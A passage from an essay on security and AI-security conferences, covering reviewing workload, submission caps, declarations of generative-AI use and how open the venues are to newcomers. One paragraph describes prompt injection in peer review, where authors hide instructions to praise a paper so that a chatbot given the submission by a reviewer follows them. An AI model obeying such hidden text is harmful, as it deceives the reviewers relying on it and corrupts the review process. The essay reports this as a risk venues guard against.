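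AISec itself received 72 submissions in 2024, compared with 32 in 2018, according to ACM's *AISec '24* (2024). Larger conferences had a much bigger problem. The blogger mohannadcse, in *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, reports that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy received 925 submissions in its first cycle that year and 1,070 in its second, and accepted just under 13% of each. This reviewer handled 20 papers, 14 of them in the first round of review. If every submission needs two first-round reviews, the two cycles need

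$$\frac{2 \times (925 + 1070)}{14} = 285$$

people willing to do as much.

Conferences responded by limiting how many papers each author could submit. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) limited each person to seven submissions per cycle to USENIX Security. If someone's name was on more, the chairs kept the seven with the lowest submission numbers and rejected the rest. A student could therefore lose a paper because a supervisor had co-authored too many others. Authors also had to register a week before the deadline and could not change the author list afterwards, so they could not drop a co-author who was over the limit.

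The cap of seven papers per cycle is still high, so it mainly affects the heads of large research groups. USENIX also abolished major revisions, so reviewers no longer have to read the same paper twice, but a promising paper with a serious flaw is now rejected. IEEE S&P (2026) threatened penalties lasting more than a year for every author on a paper sent to two conferences at once.

AISec more than doubled its committee between 2023 and 2026, and thanked people who had offered to help. To make reviewing more rewarding, the organisers set aside 15 minutes of the 2026 programme for reviewing awards and put icons beside the names of especially helpful reviewers. They explained these distinctions in an executive summary and published the code that calculated them, which they said used no language model. The chairs of USENIX Security also published a report on their decisions between the two review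 cycles. The report is available to authors on the submission site (USENIX, 2026).

### Rules for using AI

Language models could help with the workload, but they also made it easier to write a bad paper or a careless review. In 2026 AISec required every paper to end with a paragraph stating whether and how its authors had used generative AI. Reviewers had to make a similar declaration. The organisers allowed authors to use AI for writing, coding and generating data, and warned reviewers that giving a submission to an AI tool could break confidentiality.

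These declarations are hard to check, and reviewers sometimes break such promises. ICML had a stricter rule for some of its reviewers. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. Fifty-one of them had done so in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed the reviews and rejected some submissions, but stressed that it was not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews.

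USENIX set a vaguer guideline, asking authors for work that "respects the time and energy of reviewers" and warning that the chairs might reject papers that did not follow it. The wording leaves room for new tools, but authors can't tell in advance what would violate it.

The chairs could also reject a paper for attempting prompt injection. A reviewer who pastes a submission into a chatbot is in the same position as the user in Greshake's attack, because the author can hide instructions to praise the paper where a person won't see them. The people setting the rules on AI in reviewing were often experts in how to get around them. For example, one of the 2025 AISec prize winners gave a talk on such hidden instructions, according to a notice from ShanghaiTech University. The same notice lists him as co-chair of AISec's 2026 program committee, vice co-chair of USENIX Security's, and general chair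 of SaTML in 2027.

### Did the venues open up?

Of the 142 people on AISec's 2026 committee, 87 had not been on it the year before, although a few of those had served earlier. The workshop accepted more papers, covered more subjects and gave a prize for a finding by a hacker who had started with a blog. In 2025 its authors included Jaden Mu of East Chapel Hill High School, who co-wrote a paper on prompt injection with researchers at Duke University. Dreadnode's staff came second in their category without an academic co-author.

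But these newcomers all had to write the same kind of paper. In 2026, AISec required anonymous submissions of up to ten pages in a fixed format, and at least one author had to travel to The Hague to present the paper. Greshake had made the discovery, and Endres had a contact at CISPA, a research centre. The researchers there knew how to turn a demonstration into a paper with a taxonomy, a threat model and an account of related work, and how quickly they had to do it. Someone with an equally good finding but no such contacts might well have published it on a blog, where few academics would have cited it.

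The larger conferences had stricter submission requirements than the workshops. In 2026 USENIX Security required separate appendices on ethics and on access to code and data, and every author had to confirm the submission terms personally. It also rejected work on machine learning that had no relevance to the wider field of systems security. These rules are sensible protections for readers and for people the research might harm, but groups that submit every year can meet them most easily. The reviewer mohannadcse noticed that the IEEE symposium was rejecting even papers that reported real vulnerabilities.

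The fall in company authors at AISec fits this second reading, but it has another plausible explanation. By 2026 company staff could speak at Stanford, CAMLIS Red or [un]prompted, often without writing a paper, and reach more of their colleagues there. On balance, the workshops broadened who could review and what papers could be about much more than the form papers could take. The newer meetings relaxed the form as well. Their speakers gained an audience, but a talk without a paper gives other researchers little to test or cite.
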